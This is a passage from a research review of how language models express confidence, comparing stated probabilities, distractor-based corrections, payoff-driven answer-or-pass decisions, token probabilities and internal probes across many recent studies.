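On the multiple-choice tests, always reporting GPT-4.1's average accuracy as its confidence would give a Brier score of about 0.204, where lower is better. The model's single stated probability did worse than this, at 0.263, while its distribution did better, at 0.163. Qwen3-4B became far less overconfident when it gave a distribution, but it scored 0.247, compared with 0.248 for a constant report, so its probabilities were still no more useful than its average accuracy.

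Much of the improvement in calibration comes from making the probabilities add up to 1. When the researchers dropped that requirement, GPT-4.1's calibration error on the multiple-choice tests rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When they then divided each probability by the total, the error fell to 0.109, lower than when the model had to make the probabilities add up to 1 itself. The AUROC after this division was 0.750, almost as high as when the model did it.

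On open questions, division was a poor substitute for the model's own distribution, reducing GPT-4.1's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.674, compared with 0.718 for the distribution. The "None of the above" option also mattered, especially for the small model, Qwen3-4B. Without it, that model's AUROC fell from 0.681 to 0.597, probably because it had to divide all its confidence among the few answers it could name.

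Asking for probabilities over several answers can also make a model less accurate. On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 73.4% when it stated a single probability and 67.0% when it gave a distribution, and its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model solving such a problem works step by step towards one result and has no natural list of alternative answers to consider.

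### Rating rival answers separately

When a model gives probabilities for several answers at once, it can use arithmetic to make them add up, whether or not they reflect its uncertainty. Asking about each answer in a separate conversation prevents this. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example of a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is, but might be 60% confident that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confident that he was born in 1990. They call this tendency to accept whatever claim is in the prompt suggestibility, and expect it to be strongest where the model knows least.

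Their method, DiNCo, uses these contradictions to correct the original report.

1. The model answers the question and then generates several rival answers, which the researchers call distractors.
2. In separate requests, the model rates its confidence in its own answer and in each rival.
3. A second, smaller language model checks whether each rival really contradicts the answer and whether it repeats another rival. Rivals that fail these checks count for less.
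4. The software divides the confidence in the answer by the total confidence in all the candidates, unless that total is below 1.

In symbols, if f is the model's confidence in a claim and w is the weight of a rival from step 3,

adjusted confidence = f(answer) / max(1, f(answer) + Σ w × f(rival))

Asking a model to rate rival answers can separate saturated reports. Suppose a model reports 100 on its answers to two questions. On the first, it also gives 100 to each of four distinct rivals, so its adjusted confidence is 100/500, or 20%. On the second, it gives every rival 0, so its adjusted confidence stays at 100%. The original reports were identical, but the ratings of the rivals show that the model was committed to only one of the two answers.

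Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the idea on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B. As they had predicted, the model's total confidence in the candidates tended to be higher when its answer was wrong. Dividing its confidence in the answer by this total raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853 and cut the calibration error from 0.240 to 0.171. The full version of DiNCo also averages the result with the agreement among repeated answers, which raised the AUROC to 0.879 and cut the calibration error to 0.097.

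The reports also became much less saturated. After the correction, 99.8% of question pairs had different confidence values, up from 67.0%. This measure counts even tiny differences, so the rise in AUROC is better evidence that the new variation was informative.

The check for overlapping rivals is essential. Without it, the AUROC after division was 0.778, lower than with no correction. If a supposed rival is the same answer in different words, high confidence in both is consistent, and the division wrongly lowers it.

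These results used the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. DiNCo did less well when the model wrote its confidence as a number. On hard factual questions, this version gave GPT-4.1 a calibration error of 0.161, better than the 0.220 from agreement among repeated answers, but its AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.697 for DiNCo and 0.748 for agreement. With written numbers, the method mainly corrected overconfidence and was worse than agreement at finding mistakes.

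DiNCo also can't correct every confident error. If a model has a firm misconception, it will give its wrong answer a high rating and the competing answers low ones, so the division will leave its confidence unchanged.

### Several estimates of one probability

Jhang tried a prompt that asks for five estimates of the probability that a statement about an everyday scene is true, rather than probabilities for rival answers. The model also gives each estimate a weight for its plausibility, and the weighted average of the five becomes its reply. This format reduced the share of replies within five points of 0 or 100 in all 15 set-ups.

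Jhang also tested whether the replies still responded to evidence. The models judged each statement with and without one extra sentence, which human annotators had marked as making the statement more or less likely. The last two columns of the table show the average number of points the probability moved in the expected direction.

| Model | Extreme replies, one estimate | Extreme replies, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
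|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | 22.5 |

The two small models gave far fewer extreme replies, but their replies also responded much less to the evidence. The three larger models lost little or none of this responsiveness, though more of their replies remained extreme.

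Averaging explains part of this, since an average of five scattered estimates can be close to 0 or 100 only if nearly all of them are. For Qwen3-8B, using only the estimate with the greatest weight brought the movement back up to about 14 points. This didn't help for OLMo 2, where the movement was only about 5.5 points. OLMo 2's less extreme numbers were also noisier, since its replies moved in the wrong direction about 40% of the time with five estimates, compared with about 17% with one.

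Asking for weights may be part of the difficulty. In a smaller test with GPT-4o mini, asking for five estimates without weights restored about two-thirds of the lost movement. The average spread (standard deviation) of the estimates also fell from 15.2 points to 6.6.

The statements in this study have no known correct probabilities, so the results can't show whether the less extreme replies were better calibrated. The models also weren't rating their own answers. The study does show that changing the format can remove most of a small model's extreme replies while making its numbers less responsive to evidence. A drop in extreme replies therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at judging what it knows.

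## Binary formats: true or false, keep or withdraw, answer or pass

A model that can reply only "true" or "false" cannot favour round numbers, but it still needs a threshold for choosing between the two replies. Some binary formats do not specify that threshold.

| Format | What the model decides | How sure it should be to give the confident reply |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | Whether its answer is correct | More than 50% |
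| Keep or withdraw | Whether to let its answer stand | Unstated |
| Bet or no bet | Whether to bet that its answer is correct | Unstated, unless the prompt gives the odds |
| Answer or pass, for points | Whether to give an answer at all | Depends on the points |

Replying "true" or "false" has no consequences for the model. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) had models judge their own answers true or false, as Kadavath and colleagues had done. The models replied with the letter A or B, and Moon swapped the letters' meanings and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for one letter. A model that replies "true" whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong uses a 50% threshold. If it is at least 60% sure of all its answers, it should reply "true" every time, even if it can easily tell its 60% answers from its 99% ones.

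Keeping or withdrawing an answer is a decision. In Cacioli (2026), *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, models answered two-option questions, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After each answer, they chose KEEP or WITHDRAW, then BET or NO_BET on whether it was correct. The prompt attached no points to these choices, so each model had to decide for itself how bad a mistake would be. The two decisions sometimes conflicted. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew its answer but also bet that it was correct on 37% of the questions it got right.

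### The cut that a payoff implies

Points fix the position of the line. In the answer-or-pass format that Ghosh and colleagues used, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2, and a pass scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

This is better than the zero for passing only if p is above two-thirds. More generally, if a right answer earns g points, a wrong answer loses l and a pass earns s, the model should answer when

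p > (l + s) / (g + l)

Ordinary exam marking gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a pass. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than passing, so the cut, the confidence above which answering is the better choice, is zero. If a wrong answer instead loses l points, the cut is l / (1 + l), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give cuts of 50%, 75% and 90%.

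*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the cut in test instructions, but it pairs a cut of 75% with a penalty of 2, which Moon points out should be 3. A later version of the proposal, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), avoids the need to convert a cut into a penalty. By Moon's account, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing and a pass earns t, so the cut is t.

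*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives a model four-option questions under four different payoffs for right and wrong answers. If refusing scores zero, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 89% for a payoff of +1/−8, 80% for +1/−4, 20% for +4/−1, and 11% for +8/−1. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so under the last two payoffs the model should never refuse, however little it knows.

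### Building a graded estimate from binary replies

One decision shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below the cut. Asking the same question under several payoffs can narrow the range. If a model answers when a mistake loses 1 or 3 points but passes when a mistake loses 9, its confidence should be between 75% and 90%. Nineteen well-chosen payoffs would divide the whole scale into steps of five percentage points.

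This method can distinguish the imaginary models B and C, which produced identical two-valued reports earlier. B's 1,000 answers fell into three groups, which were 97.5%, 65% and 25% reliable, while C's fell into two, at 81.25% and 25%. Suppose each model knows how reliable its groups are and always chooses the action with the higher expected score.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Implied cut | Questions B answers | Questions C answers |
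|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 400 | 800 |
| 9 | 90% | 400 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1 point, the models behave identically. With a penalty of 2, B passes on its 65% group, but C cannot divide its 800 better answers, so it still gives all of them.

A model that followed every payoff would in effect receive a Brier score. Suppose a pass earns t points, and a model with confidence p answers whenever t is below p. Averaged evenly over all values of t from 0 to 1, its score on one question is

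(1 + y − (p − y)²) / 2

where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for stating p directly. Moon notes a more general result, that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores at individual cuts.

A single request can elicit a graded confidence report if it offers the model a menu of payoffs. In one prompt from *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), the model chooses a confidence level along with its answer, and that level determines how the answer is scored.

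| Level | If right | If wrong | Expected score | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | p | Below 66.7% |
| Mid | +2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | Between 66.7% and 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | Above 80% |

The middle level is worth choosing only because the penalties rise faster than the rewards. That may not be true in RadLE 2.0, a radiology test in which models rate their confidence from 0 to 4 or reply "I don't know" for zero points. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident right answer earns full points and a confident wrong one loses the same number. If the lower levels also win and lose equal amounts, a model trying to maximize its score should choose the highest level whenever it is more than 50% sure and pass otherwise, so it would use only two of the possible responses.

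### How models respond to stated payoffs

Building an estimate this way works only if models adjust their decisions to the payoff, and many barely do. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a mistake from 0.1 to 100 points, which raises the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%. The models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered nearly every question whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

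Applying the correct cut to each model's stated confidence improved the scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.688 to −0.004 for penalties of 10 points or more. (The researchers divided each score by the size of the penalty before averaging.) They conclude that the models have useful confidence estimates but fail to act on them. However, a model that passed on every question would have scored zero, and none of the ten models reached zero even with the correct cut. At these penalties, the improvement could come just from answering fewer questions, so it is weak evidence that stated confidence picked out the right answers.

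Moon tested 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. Raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% should have led to more passes, but the pass rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. With the threshold at 75%, the models passed on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they passed on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the pass rate by less than one percentage point.

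The decisions were also often inconsistent. A model with a fixed estimate of its chance of being right can't pass at a low cut and then answer the same question at a higher one. Without the extra line, the 12 versions broke this rule on 1.4% to 40.1% of the questions, averaging 13.5%. Such replies imply that the model's confidence is both below the lower cut and above the higher one, so they can't be combined into an estimate. Moon notes that stating a cut might change how sure a model is, in which case a reversal isn't necessarily an error.

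Some larger models respond to the confidence threshold for answering. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study passed more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than they would have by always passing. Moon also cites Kumaran and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o passed on 47% of four-option questions when the threshold was only 10%. Even a blind guess would have been worth giving, since it had a 25% chance of being right.

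A model that ignores payoffs may still have self-knowledge. To test the use of payoffs separately, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, stated the cutoff, and had them choose whether to give the answer. On a measure where 1 means switching exactly at the cutoff and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037, so they barely applied the cutoff even when they didn't have to estimate the probability themselves. Some versions also relied partly on their own view of the answer, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate how they apply the cutoff. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.182.

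Moon then had software apply the cut to the probability of "true", after rescaling it with marked answers. At a cut of 50%, this system answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy. At 75% it answered 17% with 82% accuracy, and at 90% it answered 4% with 89% accuracy. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7% to 9% at each cut. Their decisions to pass were therefore a poor guide to how finely software could sort their answers using the rescaled probabilities.

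### The same questions in three formats

If different formats measured the same confidence, a model's reports in one should predict its reports in another. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model received 500 questions from each of six groups: well-known facts, obscure facts, a hard factual test, grade-school maths, easier competition maths, and harder competition maths. The models gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a decision to answer or pass under the +1/−2/0 payoff.

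| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The researchers had required in advance a correlation of at least 0.60 for every pair. Some of the shortfall arises because the decisions are binary. If a quarter of them are passes, their rank correlation with a report that gives every answer a different value can't exceed 0.75, even with perfect agreement. The numbers also varied very little, since most were 90 or higher. This can hide a relationship, but it wouldn't by itself make the correlation negative.

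A model that is 90% sure of its answer should expect 0.7 points from answering and none from passing. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had reported 90 or more, about 3,500 cases. In each case, either the reported confidence was too high or the model didn't choose the option with the higher expected score. Other studies often find both faults in models, so the contradiction alone doesn't show whether the reported confidence or the decision to pass was more accurate.

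The five labels were CERTAIN, FAIRLY_CONFIDENT, SOMEWHAT_UNSURE, MOSTLY_GUESSING and NO_IDEA. The 7-billion-parameter base model used only CERTAIN and NO_IDEA, which are the most extreme labels but also the first and last in the list. If the prompt presented the labels in that order, the model may have favoured the ends of the list regardless of what the labels meant. Shuffling the labels would show whether it did.

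Because the researchers excluded the base model's labels, the study can't show whether instruction training makes models use more of them. It also covers only one family of fairly small models, and the relationship between formats may be stronger in others.

### Keep or withdraw compared with 0 to 100

Cacioli's results suggest that larger models can also do well in one format and badly in another. Twenty models took both the keep-or-withdraw test and the atlas test, which asked for 0-to-100 reports. Cacioli calculated each model's AUROC on each test, using both the keep-or-withdraw and the betting decisions for the first, and found a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of scores.

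| Model | Keep-or-withdraw decisions | AUROC of 0-to-100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew 95% of its right answers | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers | 0.765 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Withdrew wrong answers detectably more often | 0.565 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Withdrew wrong answers detectably more often | 0.505 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in opposite ways on the binary test, one by withdrawing almost everything and the other by keeping almost everything. Both separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well when they reported confidence as a number. The two Gemma models showed some ability to pick out wrong answers to withdraw, but their numerical confidence reports were of little or no use.

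DeepSeek-R1 kept only 24 of its 452 answers, and all 24 were right. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because only six of the 452 answers were wrong. A random choice of 24 would have avoided all six about 72% of the time.

The correlation of zero doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the tasks differed too. The binary test used two-option questions on topics such as invented words, implied meanings and the sizes of numbers, while the atlas used four-option exam questions. A model might judge its own answers accurately on one kind of question and poorly on the other, whatever the report format.

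With only 20 models, the comparison rules out close agreement between the two tests, but not a modest relationship. An observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.44 and 0.44. The binary results were also less stable than the 0-to-100 scores. The 0-to-100 scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between two samples of exam questions, but when Cacioli repeated the validity screen on random halves of the binary test, only six models received the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

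In the first version of the atlas, Cacioli claimed that models with valid binary decisions were still valid when they reported numbers. He withdrew the claim in the second version because of the Gemma 3 models. Someone who plans to filter answers by a model's numeric confidence therefore can't rely on the model's results in a keep-or-withdraw test.

### Certainty in words, passes and numbers

Both comparisons so far used questions where nobody knows how confident the model should be. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, avoided this problem by writing the uncertainty into the question. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 450 short stories. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case. The stamp must be in the yellow case if the story rules out the other two, but only might be there if the story rules out just the black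 one. The evidence left the answer open in 300 of the stories.

The model responded to each story in three formats, and the researchers counted how often it expressed certainty when the answer was open.

| Format | What counted as certain | False certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence about the object | "Is" rather than "might be" | 14% |
| Answering or replying "I don't know" | Any answer | 27% |
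| Confidence from 1 to 5 | Only a 5 | 80% |

The numeric format did worst even though a 4 counted as uncertain. The model gave the highest possible score in four-fifths of the cases where the story didn't settle the question.

However, the prompts differed in more than reply format. The abstention prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it couldn't determine the answer. The numeric prompt had it rate its confidence in the answer without giving an answer first. A model could be entirely sure that the correct response was "the story doesn't say" and still report a 5. Some of the 80% may therefore come from an ambiguous request.

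The researchers also found 20 features, or patterns of internal activity, inside the model that made it more likely to use words such as "might". When they tripled the strength of these features in cases where the model had been falsely certain, 30 of 82 answers changed to "I don't know", but only one of 241 scores of 5 fell. The model had given the score of 5 an average probability of 95% in those cases, so a moderate push was not enough to change it. The features that express doubt in words therefore also affect the decision to pass, but they hardly affect the numeric report.

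These results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They also concern an ability other than self-knowledge as defined here. The model had to notice that a story lacked evidence, which it could do without information about its own reliability.

### Two-point and continuous scales in people

Psychologists have found a similar effect of format in people. In experiments on artificial grammars, participants study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy when they rated each judgement from 50% to 100%, but clearly related when they chose between "more confident" and "less confident".

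This is consistent with the point that merging confidence levels can't add information, because the participants gave new reports in a different format rather than having their numbers merged into two groups. They may have found it easier to sort their judgements into two groups than to put a percentage on them. A model could likewise give a more informative report when it has fewer replies to choose from.

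## Graded signals behind a two-valued answer

A model can have a graded estimate of its confidence and still report only 0 or 100. Before writing a number, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text. Software converts the scores to probabilities, and in many confidence experiments it then prints the most probable piece and discards the rest. If the model writes each number from 0 to 100 as a single piece, the probability of the number i is

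q_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

where f_i is the score for i and the sum covers all 101 numbers. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to report confidence, starts from these probabilities.

Suppose a model rates its confidence in four answers, W to Z. For W and X, it gives "100" a probability of 0.6 and splits the rest among lower numbers.

| Answer | Probabilities of the possible reports | Printed report | Average weighted by probability |
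|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100: 0.6, 90: 0.3, 80: 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| X | 100: 0.6, 50: 0.2, 0: 0.2 | 100 | 70 |
| Y | 100: 0.55, 0: 0.45 | 100 | 55 |
| Z | 100: 0.45, 0: 0.55 | 0 | 45 |

The printed reports for W and X are identical, although their averages differ by 25 points. Y and Z have nearly the same average, but the model reports 100 for one and 0 for the other. The averages are evidence of self-knowledge only if they tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers have to test.

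Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found an extreme case of this loss in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. Its score for YES was always higher than its score for NO, but the gap was usually larger when the conclusion was valid, with an AUROC of 0.887. When the researchers counted an answer as YES only if the gap exceeded a threshold fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. This isn't a test of self-knowledge, because the model was judging conclusions supplied to it, but a model that always reports 100 could similarly have a graded signal that its reports don't show.

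### The probability of "True"

P(True), a measure that Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, recovers a graded signal by using the probability of "True" instead of the printed reply. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination. On questions with short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

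A model can split the probability of "True" among several spellings. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of common variants, such as versions in capitals or with a space in front. On science exam questions, this gave an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a Brier score of 0.36 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 for the average probability of the answer's text. Both scores are poor, since always reporting 50% would score 0.25.

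More recent comparisons of P(True) with stated confidence are mixed. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), P(True) had a lower AUROC than stated confidence for a DeepSeek model (0.920 against 0.956) and a higher one for Anthropic's Sonnet (0.959 against 0.937). Each model answered only 99 trivia questions, and DeepSeek got about nine wrong, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

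*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports that P(True) did much worse on questions about tables. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models, and for Gemini it was 0.507, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence. P(True) comes from a new judgement in a separate request, so it can contain less information than the report it is supposed to improve on.

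### Averaging over the possible numbers

A researcher can also recover a graded signal from the number itself. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, did this with Qwen3-32B, the model that used only eight distinct confidence values on film-review sentences. They weighted each possible digit by its probability:

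confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the model prints 95. Its tens digit had a probability of 0.8 of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, and its units digit had a probability of 0.7 of being 5 and 0.3 of being 0. The tens contribute 88 and the units 3.5, so the confidence is 91.5.

The formula is an approximation because the probabilities for the units digit depend on the tens digit, and the software provides them only for the tens digit that the model printed. The formula also cannot represent 100, which has three digits. For a model that mostly reports 100, a researcher would need the probabilities of the complete numbers, as in the example of answers W to Z.

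On the film-review sentences, weighting the digits raised the number of distinct confidence values from 8 to 630. But across the study's four tasks, the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the calibration error hardly changed. The extra values mostly gave users more places to set a cutoff, and separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better.

Those cutoffs can still be useful. To reach 98% accuracy on the film-review sentences, a user had to reject 39.7% of the model's labels using the printed numbers, but only 28.1% using the weighted ones. This benefit depends heavily on the target. Rejecting 23.6% of the labels using the printed numbers gave 97.9% accuracy, and one fewer mistake among the roughly 665 remaining labels would have met the target.

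Merdjanovska and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring confidence favours reports with few values. The score is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as the user rejects more of the least confident ones. By convention, accuracy counts as 100% once the user has rejected every answer.

Joining the points with straight lines makes confidence reports look more informative than they are. For a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports the same confidence, the area under the curve comes out at 0.85 instead of 0.70. This probably happened with GPT-5-nano in Sun and colleagues' study.

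The researchers recommend a stepped curve, which stays flat until the next cutoff that the reports allow. With this curve, agreement among four repeated answers fell from first to last among five methods, and its area dropped from 0.808 to 0.683. The area for the probability of the label's text, which has many distinct values, stayed at 0.723. The weighted digits did best, with an area of 0.736, compared with 0.713 for the printed numbers. A stepped curve can be slightly too strict, because a user could reject a random part of a tied group and get some of the improvement early, but it is still much closer to what a user could achieve than the curve it replaces.

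In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), a similar average over digits also varied more than the printed numbers. Using it to decide which attempts a model should learn most from did not consistently improve training, and under one method it made the model less accurate in mathematics and coding.

### Asking more than once

Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities. A user can still estimate the weighted average by asking for the confidence repeatedly, with each reply sampled according to its probability, and averaging the replies. For both W and X in the example, about 60% of the replies would be 100, and the rest would differ between the two answers.

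Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged four stated confidences in this way and got an AUROC of 0.678, slightly better than the 0.670 from weighting the digits. Averaging used 6.8 times the resources of asking for a label alone, while weighting the digits used 1.7 times.

Agreement among repeated answers measures how stable an answer is without asking the model to state its confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) combined agreement with stated confidence on mathematics problems, and the combination separated right answers from wrong ones better than either signal alone. The two signals therefore contain partly different information. Like DiNCo, neither signal is likely to reveal a misconception the model holds firmly.

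### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that estimates something from a model's internal state. At each of its layers, a model represents each piece of text as a list of thousands of numbers. A researcher records one such list for each answer, marks the answers, and finds the weights that best separate right from wrong. A common formula is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of numbers, w contains one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. The researcher then tests the probe on answers it was not fitted to.

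*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared probes, token probabilities and stated confidence on the same answers from Gemma 3 4B, before training the model to give more informative reports. The model answered 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% right, but 97.7% of its confidence reports were at the top of the scale.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 |
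| Entropy of the answer's first piece of text | 0.701 |
| Weakest of six probes | 0.619 |
| Probe chosen in advance as the main one | 0.805 |
| Strongest of six probes | 0.837 |

The entropy measures how widely the model spread its probabilities over the ways to begin its answer. It is low when one beginning is much more probable than the others. It required no training, yet it separated right answers from wrong ones far better than the stated confidence did. The strongest probe read the middle layer at the end of the answer. Choosing the best of six probes after seeing the results exaggerates its performance a little, but the probe chosen in advance did nearly as well.

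Cacioli also gives an AUROC of 0.999 for ten repeated answers. This is not comparable with the other figures because it is based on how many of the ten answers were right, which requires the answer key. It does show how consistent the model was. On another 2,000 questions, the model got 84.6% either right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

### Three signals on the same questions

On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, agreement among ten answers, and a probe. They obtained the stated confidence by converting their five labels to probabilities.

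| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The models were right on 28% of the questions, so a perfect signal would have a resolution of 0.202. Stated confidence reached about 16% of that, the probe 25%, and agreement 31%. Stated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe, but the difference almost disappeared (0.033 against 0.034) when the researchers used 10 groups instead of 15.

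The resolution figures probably overstate how well each signal picked out individual mistakes. The researchers recalibrated each signal separately for each combination of model and question group. Even a label that never varied would therefore get a higher value in an easy group than in a hard one, which would add to its resolution. This affects all three signals, so the differences between them are more informative than the totals.

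The probe was also at a disadvantage because it read only the question, before the model had answered. Ghosh and colleagues had trained it to predict disagreement among repeated answers rather than correctness, and a probe trained on correctness might have done better.

A probe doesn't always separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own report. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an AUROC of 0.756, almost identical to the 0.758 for the model's stated probabilities. The probe was better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093. Adjusting the stated probabilities might have reduced their error by a similar amount, so this result is little evidence of hidden self-knowledge.

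### The same answer can have different token probabilities

Comparisons between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities depend on the prompt used to measure those probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its probability.

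When the answer followed the bare question, its token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, its token probability had an average AUROC of 0.757. The choice of prompt therefore changed which signal appeared more informative on average. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the ranking of the two signals reversed between prompts, with statistical support for both rankings.

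Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, brought the two signals roughly level. The prompt also changed the average probability of the same answers, which was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so the answers looked underconfident in the first test and overconfident in the second.

This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that token probabilities contain more, or less, information than a model's report. Cacioli's result for Gemma 3 4B largely avoids the problem because the entropy came from the same reply that contained the model's answer and confidence.

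### How the signal reaches the report

If a model's internal state contains information about whether its answer is right, something must keep some of that information out of its confidence report. Three studies have tried to trace how the information gets from the internal state to the report.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence when asked for it or while processing its answer. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, whose reports were reasonably informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The prompt contained the answer, a line break, and then the request for confidence. The model processes text in order, so its state at the line break can't depend on the request.

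The researchers took the model's state at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted it at the same place after a high-confidence answer. The model then reported lower confidence, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised confidence. Swaps between answers with similar confidence did not have these effects, nor did inserting states one position later.

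The researchers also blocked the model's access to particular parts of the text just as it was about to report its confidence. Blocking direct access to the question and answer had little effect. With a short prompt, blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of reports, roughly twice as many as in the control condition. These results suggest that the model forms an estimate as it finishes processing the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked. The effects were partial, so other routes probably contribute.

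The stored estimate contains more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in reported confidence, while the state at the line break explained 38%. The study shows that a report can draw on an earlier judgement of the answer, but it doesn't explain why other models report 100 almost every time.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a mismatch between the internal signals for accuracy and for stated confidence. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. One probe predicted how often a model would solve a problem, and another predicted the confidence it would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal states. They compared the two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which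 is 1 if they match, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to read it out. The geometry alone only weakly supports this, because even two random directions are usually almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and two probes can make similar predictions with very different weights. Miao and Ungar address the second problem with further analyses that compare groups of directions.

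A second comparison measured the cosine between two average differences, one between high- and low-confidence states and the other between high- and low-accuracy states. The cosine reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for both confidence and a solution. Miao and Ungar suggest that reasoning interferes with the confidence signal. But their combined prompt asked for confidence first, and they recorded the states before the model wrote anything, so at most the instruction to solve the problem caused the reversal, not a written solution.

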